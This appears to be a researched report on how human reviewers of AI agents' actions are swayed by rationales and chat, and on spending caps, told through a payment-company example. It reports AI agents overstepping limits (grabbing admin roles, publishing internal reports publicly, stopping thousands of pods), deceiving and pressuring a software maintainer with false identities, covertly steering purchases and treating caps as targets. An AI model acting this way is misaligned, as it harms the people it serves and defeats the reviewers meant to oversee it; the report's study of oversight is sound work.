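The company's clerk caught 15 of 20 wrong payments and falsely refused 10 of 980 right ones, for an accuracy of 98.5%. If rationales cut the false refusals to five but also cut the catches to 11, the company would save about $100 in staff time, at $20 for each false refusal, and lose about $8,000 on four more wrong payments of average size. Reporting only accuracy would hide this loss, because accuracy would rise to 98.6%.

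The reviewers in the table have become readier to approve, but they still tell right recommendations from wrong ones about as well as before, with a *d′* of about 1.0 in both columns. The gap between right and wrong recommendations followed nevertheless shrinks from 35 points to 30, because people who already follow most of the right recommendations have less room to follow more. The narrower gap in the exploratory result from Marusich and colleagues therefore does not, on its own, prove that rationales make people worse at judging recommendations. This distinction does not affect the company's losses, but it does affect the remedy, since a reviewer who is merely too willing to approve can improve by becoming more cautious.

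### When a rationale makes errors easier to find

The best evidence in favour of rationales comes from a study that used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by Ruth Cohen and colleagues, compared four ways of presenting an AI's answers to these questions. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), 80 people each worked through ten questions, and the AI was right 60% of the time.

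| What participants saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and its stated probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People with the model's rationale accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. The rationale must have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, because greater willingness to agree could not have produced both changes. They were also the only group to score higher than the AI's own 60%, but they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

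The same research produced a very different result on visual puzzles in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. SmarterArticles reports that participants who read a language model's rationale corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, while those who saw a stated probability corrected 37.5%. Each group had 20 people, and the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .055). The paper was first called *The Persuasion Paradox*, but in August 2026 Cohen and colleagues gave it a more cautious title and removed the word "persuasion" from the text.

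The contrast is most likely due to the effort of checking. If a rationale claims that an LSAT argument confuses correlation with cause, the reader can reread the passage to check. To check a verbal description of a visual pattern, the reader has to translate it back into shapes, and many people will not bother. SmarterArticles connects this with five studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit, and that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier. This would also fit the research on skin lesions that DHInsights (2026) describes, in which explanations did more harm than good in some situations, since written reasons about an image are hard for a layperson to check. But the LSAT and puzzle experiments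 also differed in their models and styles of explanation, so they do not establish that the effort of checking caused the contrast.

At the payment company, this idea makes some rationales look much more useful than others. Suppose the agent recommends paying for a repair and writes, "This is covered by clause 4.2 of the contract." A clerk who can open clause 4.2 with one click may find that it covers materials but not labour, and so catch the error in the recommendation. If the agent instead writes, "The supplier changed banks in March," and the clerk has no record of the change, the clerk has another reason to approve but no way to check it.

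People must still be willing to check. According to SmarterArticles, most of the LSAT participants had a background in science or engineering, and all received a bonus for each correct answer. The AI was also wrong 40% of the time, so anyone who read closely would soon find an error. Where only one recommendation in 50 is wrong, most checks find nothing, and fewer reviewers will keep checking, according to the cost-benefit account.

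Some reviewers will avoid a rationale because of what it may reveal. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders, with an AI predicting which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. When their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these improved their decisions. Reviewers who would benefit from an optional rationale may therefore not read it, particularly if they have a stake in approving.

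A rationale can raise the number of refusals without improving them. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI predicted from a biography whether someone was a teacher or a professor, and participants saw which words the AI had relied on. They overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlighted words concerned gender than when they concerned the job, but those refusals were no more accurate than the others. The equivalent in the payment company would be a clerk who refuses payments with badly written rationales and catches no more fraud.

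Reviewing the quality of the reasons is a poor substitute for reviewing the recommendation. After the screening experiment, MIT Solve used an AI tool to help sort real applications and then audited its output in *Did AI Get It Right?*. Staff agreed with 70 of 80 pass-or-fail decisions. But for 53% of the applications that both the tool and the staff rejected, the staff judged at least one of the tool's listed reasons to be incorrect. A reviewer who overruled the tool whenever they found a bad reason would have reversed more than half of the rejections that staff thought correct. The tool's longer written rationales did better, with 63% clear and accurate enough to share with applicants.

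### Confidence and misleading rationales

A rationale can make a reviewer more confident in a decision, whether or not it improves the decision. In another part of the puzzle research, which SmarterArticles describes, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. They were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, with little change in confidence. When they then saw an explanation, in words or as a heatmap, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not (48.8%). Marusich and colleagues cite a similar finding from *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when given an explanation. In their own experiment, Marusich and colleagues found no substantial effect of rationales on how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy, possibly because participants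 saw the right answer every time.

A clerk's confidence matters in an approval step because clerks call to check when they are in doubt. If a rationale removes the doubt without settling the question, the clerk will skip the call that would have caught the error. Asking clerks how sure they are is a weak safeguard because a clerk swayed in this way will report being sure.

In the experiments by Lane, Marusich and their colleagues, the model's rationales supported the answers it had given. When an answer was wrong, its rationale was wrong too, but nobody had designed it to deceive. A misleading rationale is designed to lead the reader to a false conclusion. The deception can originate outside the model. For example, a fraudster might send the payment company a forged letter about a change of bank, which the agent then reads and repeats to the clerk as fact.

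There is less evidence on misleading rationales, but it suggests they have a stronger effect. Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. Marusich and colleagues, who did not test deception themselves, add that deceptive explanations can also persuade people more than no explanation. This may be because a dishonest argument can make up the exact detail the reader was missing, while an honest argument for a wrong answer is limited to real facts. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that fitting an explanation to a person's decision criteria can also steer the decision, especially when the content is inaccurate but plausible.

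So false content may be a bigger danger than forceful style. The comparison is loose, because Danry and colleagues measured beliefs about misinformation, while Marusich and colleagues measured predictions about strangers. Neither experiment involved approving a payment or a command, and the size of the effect on such approvals is unknown.

The payment company can at least make a rough estimate for good-faith rationales. Of its 20 wrong payments a month, eight broke a rule in the contract, and the clerk was expected to catch 31% of those. If rationales lowered that rate by the 12 points that Lane and colleagues found for matters of judgement, the company would approve about one more wrong payment a month, on top of the 11 to 17 it already expected. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the 12 points cover right and wrong recommendations together and come from a different task.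 But the estimate suggests that good-faith rationales make the existing problem only modestly worse, and they may reduce it if they point the clerk to the right clause.

A misleading rationale could do much more harm with the four payments that go to a changed bank account, but only if the clerk can see the account number. The earlier estimate assumed that the screen doesn't show it, so the clerk would catch none of these payments with or without a misleading rationale. At a company where clerks see new account numbers and normally phone the supplier, a false statement that someone has already confirmed the change could cut the catch rate from nearly all to nearly none.

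## Judging whether conversation with the model sways the reviewer

A clerk who doubts a payment can phone the supplier or, if the approval screen has a chat box, ask the agent, which is much quicker. The agent might expose an error, for example by contradicting itself, or it might talk the clerk out of a justified doubt. Experiments have found both effects, but the second is more common. People tend to move towards the model's answer even when it is wrong, and they learn to discount a bad adviser only if someone tells them the right answers afterwards.

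### Talking people out of right answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

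During the first four discussions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched to its answer:

| Experiment and adviser | Told the right answers? | Switched if adviser had always been right | Switched if right half the time | Switched if always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
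| 1: AI chat | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI chat | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI chat | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI chat | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: AI chat | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: chat with a person | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after each discussion. They relied less on advisers with worse records, but 61% still switched answers when the adviser had been wrong four times in a row. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the last question was the one the students felt least sure about. The students were no more accurate on that question after the discussions (51% before, 47% after), yet their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

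Experiment 2 repeated the procedure without telling students the right answers, and the adviser's record then made no difference. Because the two experiments ran at different times, Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. In this harder test, the last question was the one each student was most confident of having answered correctly, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it. The 67% in the table is therefore the share of students who abandoned a correct answer after talking to an adviser that had been right until then.

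When students received feedback, only 21% switched if the adviser had always been wrong. Without feedback, 48% switched with that adviser, compared with 38% with the one that had always been right. That ten-point difference could easily be chance, but students without feedback showed no sign of having learned to distrust the bad adviser.

Feedback also had a drawback. When the adviser had been right every time until its final answer, 67% of students who received feedback accepted that wrong answer, compared with 38% of those who received none. Students had correctly learned from the feedback that the adviser was reliable, which probably made its one error more convincing. The researchers had not planned a direct test of this comparison, but it matters for an approval step because most agents in use will be right most of the time.

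Experiment 3 also measured how much the chat added to a bare recommendation. Half the students saw only a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer, and 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a chat. Both groups received the same recommendation, so the 25-point gap measures persuasion rather than automation bias. However, the hint gave no reasons, so the gap includes the effect of reasons and any effect of being able to ask questions. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues in which it made little difference whether people only read an AI's argument or could also question the AI. Much of the chat's influence may therefore come from the reasons it contains.

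### Why approval queues rarely correct misplaced trust

Jones and colleagues expect the kind of feedback they gave to be rare outside the laboratory. People usually ask a model about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting its errors. The outcome may arrive months later, depend on many other things or never become clear.

All of this applies to the payment company. It may not discover a duplicate payment until the annual audit, long after the clerk has forgotten the chat that led to it, and it may never discover an inflated invoice. Most approval queues probably resemble the experiments' condition without feedback, though the experiments did not involve an approval queue.

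A queue may be worse in one respect, because clerks hear about false refusals but seldom about wrong approvals. Most of the feedback they get therefore confirms that the agent was right, which could push them towards the 67% in Experiment 3 rather than the 38%. Seeded errors can supply the missing feedback on wrong approvals if the company tells clerks the result.

Some participants noticed that an adviser was unreliable but didn't act on it. In Experiment 1, students rated the reliability of the always-wrong adviser at 2.5 out of 7, although most had just accepted its last answer. In Experiment 2, even without feedback, students judged that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the other two, but they followed all three equally often. So if clerks say in a survey that they don't trust the agent, their company can't conclude that they resist it.

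Students were also poor at telling why an adviser was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them. A clerk who mistakes deception for honest error might correct one payment and leave a compromised agent running.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, with human advisers. Participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of discussions and with human advisers in 65%, including discussions in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser and participant disagreed on the first question, before the adviser had a track record, the figures were 83% and 50%. But the human advisers were other participants whom the researchers had told to defend a randomly chosen answer, so they were a weak comparison.

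*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against a much higher standard: 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Members of the public rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a debater or an AI. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about something neutral.

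The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9. A further experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 7 pence.

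The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants who read a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

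This may be the finding most relevant to an approval chat. A clerk who asks one question and gets ten claims in reply has more to check, and the length of the reply may feel like evidence. Shorter replies might help, but the experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which matters. It also measured opinions, not whether people approved wrong actions.

Flattery may also contribute. Jones and colleagues classified the tactics used in their conversations and found that the odds of success were about 1.5 times as high when the AI flattered the participant. Because a model may flatter people who are already starting to agree with it, the researchers also looked at only its first message and controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. The odds were then about 2.5 times as high. This is still a correlation, because nobody assigned flattery at random. Removing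 flattery would probably not make the chat harmless, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered participants in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

Jones and colleagues pooled the discussions in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. They found that the AI won people over 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and still did so 71% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. The estimated advantage for true claims grew with people's prior confidence, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 at 90%. One-line hints showed no such advantage, which suggests that conversation can help someone who knows the subject find the weak points in a false argument. But clerks will usually open the chat about payments they are unsure of, where this protection is weakest.

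When an AI argued for a wrong answer against someone who disagreed, it gave up its position in 11% of conversations. But every concession came from GPT-4.5, and almost half concerned a single question whose wrong answer was especially hard to defend. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. Both models had instructions to persuade, so an ordinary payment agent might back down more readily.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

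Recchia and colleagues studied a more ordinary case than an adviser instructed to deceive, in which people check an AI that is meant to answer correctly and usually does. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in a live chat and then gave a final answer. They spent about seven minutes on each question and received advice on how to cross-examine the model, such as asking for specific facts first. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

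The chat raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. They moved towards those answers even when the answers were wrong, though only about half as far as when the answers were right.

Each participant had one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 ended up with the right answer, a rough catch rate of 37.5%. On the questions the model had got right, participants rejected its answer about 18% of the time. Together, the two rates give a *d′* of roughly 0.6, so participants could tell right answers from wrong ones, but not well.

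Cross-examination accounts for only some of those 72 successes. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 simply gave the right answer during the chat after getting the question wrong earlier. In 40, or 21% of the 192, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. The researchers warn that this method may stop working with models that contradict themselves less or deceive competently.

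Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the chat. They were more accurate than the other half on questions the model had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was not reliably higher, at 73% against 69%. The first result is more interesting because an approval step exists mainly to stop wrong actions, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

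Live chat had looked better in an earlier study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants did worse when the conversation went beyond one exchange. They suspect that people relied on their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferred to the model. Similarly, a clerk who knows that a supplier never bills twice in a month can contribute that knowledge without being skilled at questioning the agent.

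In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, outside research replaced the chat, and 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read a fixed answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Experts judged that, for every wrong answer, at least one of these points was likely to lead towards the truth. But the list did not help overall, and research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. People may look for support for an answer they already have, which is the confirmation bias that the paper's title refers to.

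### What carries over to a reviewer with documents

Opinions and donations, unlike approvals, have no correct answer. Hackenburg and colleagues measured support for policies, so they could not measure a catch rate. A 13-point shift in opinion also does not mean that a chat would reverse 13% of refusals. A small shift might change the decision of a clerk who was nearly ready to approve, but not that of one looking at an invoice for twice the agreed price.

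The AI's persuasive effect faded with time. Five to ten months later, its effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading wouldn't protect an approval step, because a persuaded clerk approves the payment within minutes, before any doubt returns.

Documents should help reviewers more than prior knowledge alone, which is all that participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues could rely on. Those participants also had no financial reason to get the answers right. A clerk can open the order and see that the agent has the amount wrong. Documents help less when they need interpretation, as the freelancers' research suggests, and they don't help at all if the only evidence for a claim is the agent's own statement.

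The effect of training is harder to judge. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, while people who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder. But these were self-ratings, mostly from undergraduates, so we can infer little from them about an accountant who has handled the same suppliers for ten years.

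A real reviewer has resisted this kind of pressure at least once. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test of AI agents on a cyber-security task. One agent, without instructions to deceive anyone, proposed a malicious change to a real software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, but one refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would hold out. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the event also doesn't show how likely such behaviour is in ordinary use. AISI adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

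The payment company can estimate whether a chat box would help by setting the errors it exposes against the correct refusals it reverses. If *c* is the catch rate without chat, *r* the share of correct refusals that the chat reverses and *g* the share of missed errors that it exposes, then

catch rate with chat = *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*g*.

The clerk's estimated catch rate was about 43%. Suppose the clerk discusses every payment with the agent, and *r* is also 43%, midway between the two results for chat without feedback in Experiment 3. To keep the catch rate the same, the chat would have to expose about a third of the errors the clerk had missed. If it exposed 21% of them, the share of wrong answers that questioning helped people correct in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the catch rate would fall to about 36%. The clerk would then catch about seven of the 20 wrong payments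 instead of eight or nine.

An *r* of 43% is probably too high for an agent that argues in good faith with a clerk who has the records open. If the clerk checked the agent's answers against those records and *r* fell to 10%, the chat would need to expose only about 8% of the missed errors to do as much good as harm. Neither rate is known for payments, but the company can measure both by giving the same seeded errors to comparable groups of clerks, some with the chat box and some without.

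## Setting the cap and working out what it leaves exposed

A cap limits losses even when nobody notices that a payment is wrong. If software enforces the company's $5,000 limit, it holds no matter how persuasive the agent is or how tired the clerk is. But it limits only the size of each payment, and all 20 of the month's wrong payments can fall within both of the company's caps.

### What each kind of cap bounds

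Besides capping single payments, running totals and rates, a company can limit who may receive money. *RATION* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, includes such limits, which restrict an action to values the user has authorised.

| Kind of cap | Example | What it bounds | Wrong payments that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | $5,000 a payment | The size of one mistake | Any number of smaller ones |
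| Running total | $2.2 million a month | The sum lost by the end of the month | All of them, until the total is reached |
| Rate | 60 payments a day | How fast losses grow before someone notices | A slow, steady stream |
| Permitted recipients | A list of suppliers' bank accounts | Who can receive money | Duplicates and inflated invoices from listed suppliers |

The software that applies a cap compares an amount, a count or an account number with a limit. It has no information about whether the repair took place or the price was fair. Luo and Leon-Garcia (*Agent-Native Applications*, 2026) call the set of permitted actions a "behavioral envelope". The envelope holds whether or not the agent restrains itself, but the agent still reasons freely inside it, and the company's wrong payments occur within those limits.

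A list of permitted bank accounts would help this company more than a lower dollar limit. Of its 20 wrong payments, four go to a changed bank account that the clerk's screen doesn't show. The list would stop all four if someone confirms each new account with the supplier before adding it. Wrong approvals would fall from about 11 a month to about seven, because the list covers the one kind of error that the clerk can't see. A list of supplier names would stop none of the four, since the fraudster uses a real supplier's name.

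Lists can also be too broad to limit anything. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Many of those rules permit interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code.

A running total is harder to get right than a per-payment limit, because the software has to add up the right amounts at the right time. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases are each within the first limit but together exceed the second, and only a system that keeps the day's total can detect this. If each supplier has its own limit, a supplier recorded under two names gets two allowances.

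Kurady and colleagues also describe systems that check limits too early. In their insurance example, a manager must review any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. An account passes at $210,000, then a late document shows another $75,000 in losses, and nobody checks the new total against the limit. At the payment company, a $300 delivery charge might be added to a $4,900 invoice after the check. Checking the final amount immediately before payment avoids this.

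Two requests that arrive together can each pass against the same remaining budget and jointly exceed it. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, prevents this by checking the daily, weekly and monthly totals and reserving the amount in a single step. When one agent hands work to another, *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, takes the second agent's allowance out of the first's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent's budget could grow when it handed work on.

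Overlapping rules can also weaken the cap. Under *AESP*, a payment goes through if any applicable rule permits it, so the loosest rule sets the limit. If the company added a rule with a $20,000 limit for an emergency and nobody removed it afterward, the $5,000 cap would no longer restrict the payments covered by the new rule.

Leaving the agent to keep the total itself is riskier still. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether agents respect permissions recorded in a company's systems. One privacy task capped a cumulative cross-border total. Agents took the action in 2 of 18 runs when the records showed it was not permitted, and in 26 of 36 when the deciding record was missing. The researchers singled out this task afterwards because it had the most failures. Across all 27 tasks, the rates were 3.5% and 10.3%.

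### Expected loss and worst case

The expected number of wrong approvals, *Np*(1 − *c*), becomes an expected loss once the company multiplies it by *L*, the average loss on a wrong payment that gets through:

expected loss = *Np*(1 − *c*)*L*.

The worst case assumes that every recommendation is wrong and that the clerk approves them all, so it depends only on the caps:

worst case = the smaller of *N* × per-action cap and the total cap.

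A thousand payments of $5,000 would come to $5 million, so the monthly total applies first and the worst case is $2.2 million. The expected loss is far smaller, and it varies with the catch rate:

| Catch rate | Wrong payments approved | Loss at $2,000 each | Loss at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| 50% | 10 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 43% | 11.4 | $22,800 | $57,000 |
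| 13.6% | 17.28 | $34,560 | $86,400 |
| 5% | 19 | $38,000 | $95,000 |
| 0% | 20 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's coding trial and is only an illustration here. The last column shows the result if every wrong payment equals the cap, as might happen if a fraudster knew the limit. The $5,000 cap is useful in that case because without it the fraudster could ask for more.

The monthly cap, however, never stops these errors, because the company sized it for legitimate spending. The 980 correct payments total $1.96 million in an average month. Even if all 20 wrong payments were for $5,000 and the clerk approved every one, the month's total would be $2.06 million, still $140,000 below the cap. In an average month, the company could make 120 wrong payments of $2,000 before the cap blocked anything, and the next payment, which it would block, would probably be legitimate.

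The table also shows what persuasion could cost, since each percentage point of catch rate is worth $400 a month. If a chat box lowered the catch rate from 43% to 36%, as in the earlier estimate, the company would lose $2,800 a month. A fall from 50% to 13.6% would cost it $14,560 a month.

If persuasion affects only the clerk, it can't push the loss above the figure in the bottom row, because there are only 20 wrong payments to approve. For the loss to be bigger, the agent must recommend more wrong payments or larger ones, for example because a fraudster has taken control of it through a document. The share of wrong recommendations is then no longer 2%, and the total cap becomes the limit that matters. The clerk's review therefore reduces everyday losses, which the total cap doesn't affect, and the cap limits the loss in a rare disaster where the clerk approves nearly everything.

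### How bias can persist or grow under a cap

No published experiment appears to test whether an AI can persuade a reviewer to approve actions within an authorised cap. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a similar set-up, in which an AI has up to ten rounds of conversation to persuade a participant to give up a simulated $100. But the participant is guarding the money, not reviewing requests to spend it. We can therefore only infer that persuasion probably works about as well below the cap as it would without one, because a cap limits the size of a payment but doesn't change the argument for it.

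Even when persuasion can't change how much is spent, it can change who gets the money. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular ebook readers each chose one book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored title. With a chatbot that merely listed those titles first, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored titles, 61.2% did. When they told it to promote them covertly, 40.7% did, and only about 15% of participants reported noticing any bias.

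Each participant could choose only one book, but that limit did not stop the chatbot from steering the choice. Participants who had faced persuasion were about as willing as the others to keep their book when offered $1 instead, so asking whether they valued their choice would not have revealed the steering. Unlike reviewers at an approval step, the participants were shopping for themselves, with little at stake and no right answer.

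Suppose that 100 of the company's monthly payments involve a choice between approved suppliers, and that one supplier charges 10% more for the same $2,000 job. If the agent steered as effectively as the openly promoting chatbot, which added 34 percentage points to the effect of listing titles first, the company would overpay by about $6,800 a month. All of those payments would be under the cap and go to permitted recipients.

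Splitting a fraud into smaller payments gives the clerk more chances to notice it, although small payments attract less attention and lengthen the queue, which may tire the clerk. To take $50,000, a fraudster needs ten payments of $5,000 or 100 payments of $500. At a catch rate of 13.6% per payment, the chance that all ten large payments pass is about 23%, while the chance that all 100 small ones pass is less than one in a million.

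That calculation assumes the clerk judges each payment independently, but a clerk who accepts the first forged invoice will probably accept the next. The extra chances to catch the fraud also help little unless a refusal prompts someone to check the supplier's other payments. A company that refuses one $500 invoice and pays the other 99 still loses $49,500.

#### When the cap becomes a target

An agent told its limit may spend up to it. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) gave support agents a request for an immediate $1,200 refund. The agents could refund at most $500 at a time, and the right response was to pass the request to someone senior without refunding anything. In 60 runs across six models, no refund exceeded $500, but in nine runs the agent refunded exactly $500, which the customer had neither asked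 for nor accepted.

All nine refunds came from two of the six models, so not every agent does this. The experiment used only one limit, so it can't show whether refunds would have risen with a higher one. The perfect record is weaker evidence of enforcement than it looks, because only one agent tried to exceed the limit. The researchers work for Skilder, whose product they were testing, and their simulation had no human reviewer. A reviewer who saw a $500 refund under a $500 limit might well have found it reasonable.

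The way the company words the limit may affect how much the agent recommends spending. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents, distinguishes a cap from a target such as "around" a certain sum, because a target gives the agent a price range to aim for. An instruction such as "you have $5,000 for this repair" can sound like a target. To check its own agent, the company could adapt the method in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which gives AI buyers five budgets for the same product, from 20% below the wholesale price to 20% above the retail price. If the agent recommends paying more when only its budget has been raised, it is treating the cap as a target.

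Human officials also respond to limits. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose which firms could bid for contracts below certain values. After the reform, contracts bunched just under the new thresholds. The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to anonymous firms, which can hide their owners.

An earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (Palguta and Pertold, 2015), gives more detail, though its figures may differ from the published ones. Officials estimated the value of each contract themselves before inviting bids, which made the estimates easy to adjust. After the reform, the number of construction contracts no more than 250,000 crowns (about $12,500) below the threshold rose by 156%. The researchers estimate that manipulation affected about 11% of all contracts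 awarded through the new procedure. Inflation doesn't explain the clustering, because it stayed at the legal threshold while construction prices rose.

Officials might do this to save their organisation time, to save themselves effort or to favour a firm they are connected to. The rise in anonymous winners suggests favouritism in some cases, but it doesn't rule out the other two motives. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found similar bunching in Italian public works. It reduced the number of bidders, had mixed effects on the discounts they offered and had positive effects on other outcomes. One possible reason, given on the economic policy website VoxEU, is that Italy's procurement rules are among the strictest in the world, so avoiding them may sometimes improve the result.

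These studies concern people who set contract values, not people who review an AI's recommendations. A procurement threshold changes the procedure for spending but doesn't forbid it, so it resembles a cap above which a payment needs a senior manager's approval. With such a cap, the company should expect suppliers, employees and perhaps the agent to keep amounts just under the limit. It can compare the number of payments between $4,500 and $5,000 before and after it introduces the cap. An increase is a reason to look at those payments, but it may only mean that the limit is too low for ordinary work.

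#### Whether reviewers relax

A clerk who knows that software blocks large payments may review the remaining ones less carefully. There also appears to be no direct experiment on this. The idea is plausible because, in Skitka's flight simulations, students with an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one. But a cap gives no advice about individual payments, so clerks may not rely on it in the same way.

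The company can work out how much less careful the clerk could become before the cap stopped saving money. Suppose a per-payment cap reduces the average wrong payment from $3,000 to $2,000, and the clerk catches 50% of wrong payments without the cap. Of the 20 wrong payments a month, 10 would then get through without the cap, costing $30,000. With the cap, the loss would reach $30,000 only if the catch rate fell to 25%, so the cap is worth having unless it makes the clerk miss half of the errors he or she used to catch.

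### Harms without a price and actions that cannot be undone

A dollar limit gives no protection against an action that costs nothing to carry out, such as a click that confirms a deletion. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) list deleted files, leaked secrets and lasting misconfigurations among the mistakes agents can make in live software. They also point out that two sets of permitted actions can look equally capable but differ in how far a mistake spreads and whether anyone can reverse it.

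Anthropic used a severity scale of this kind to grade what agents had done in Claude Code. An action scores 0 if the user can fully reverse it and it stays in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all of its source code, scores 10. Of the sessions with manual approval that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for. This shows that approval prompts let some very serious actions through, but the figure is not a general failure rate, because a model did the grading and the sessions were not a random sample.

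Limits on counts, destinations and permissions can do for these harms what dollar limits do for payments. Anthropic describes three actions that its automated checker blocked inside the company, and each suggests a different cap:

- An agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are units of running software. A limit of 20 at a time would have contained the damage.
- Another agent, unable to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. No limit on the number of uploads helps here, because one is enough, but a list of permitted destinations would.
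- A third needed read-only access to billing data and reached for a role with full administrative control. A list of roles that agents may assign would have ruled that out.

Reversibility matters for payments as well. The company can usually recover an overpayment to a regular supplier from the next invoice, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster. If *r* is the share of the money that the company gets back, then

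unrecovered loss = *Np*(1 − *c*)*L*(1 − *r*).

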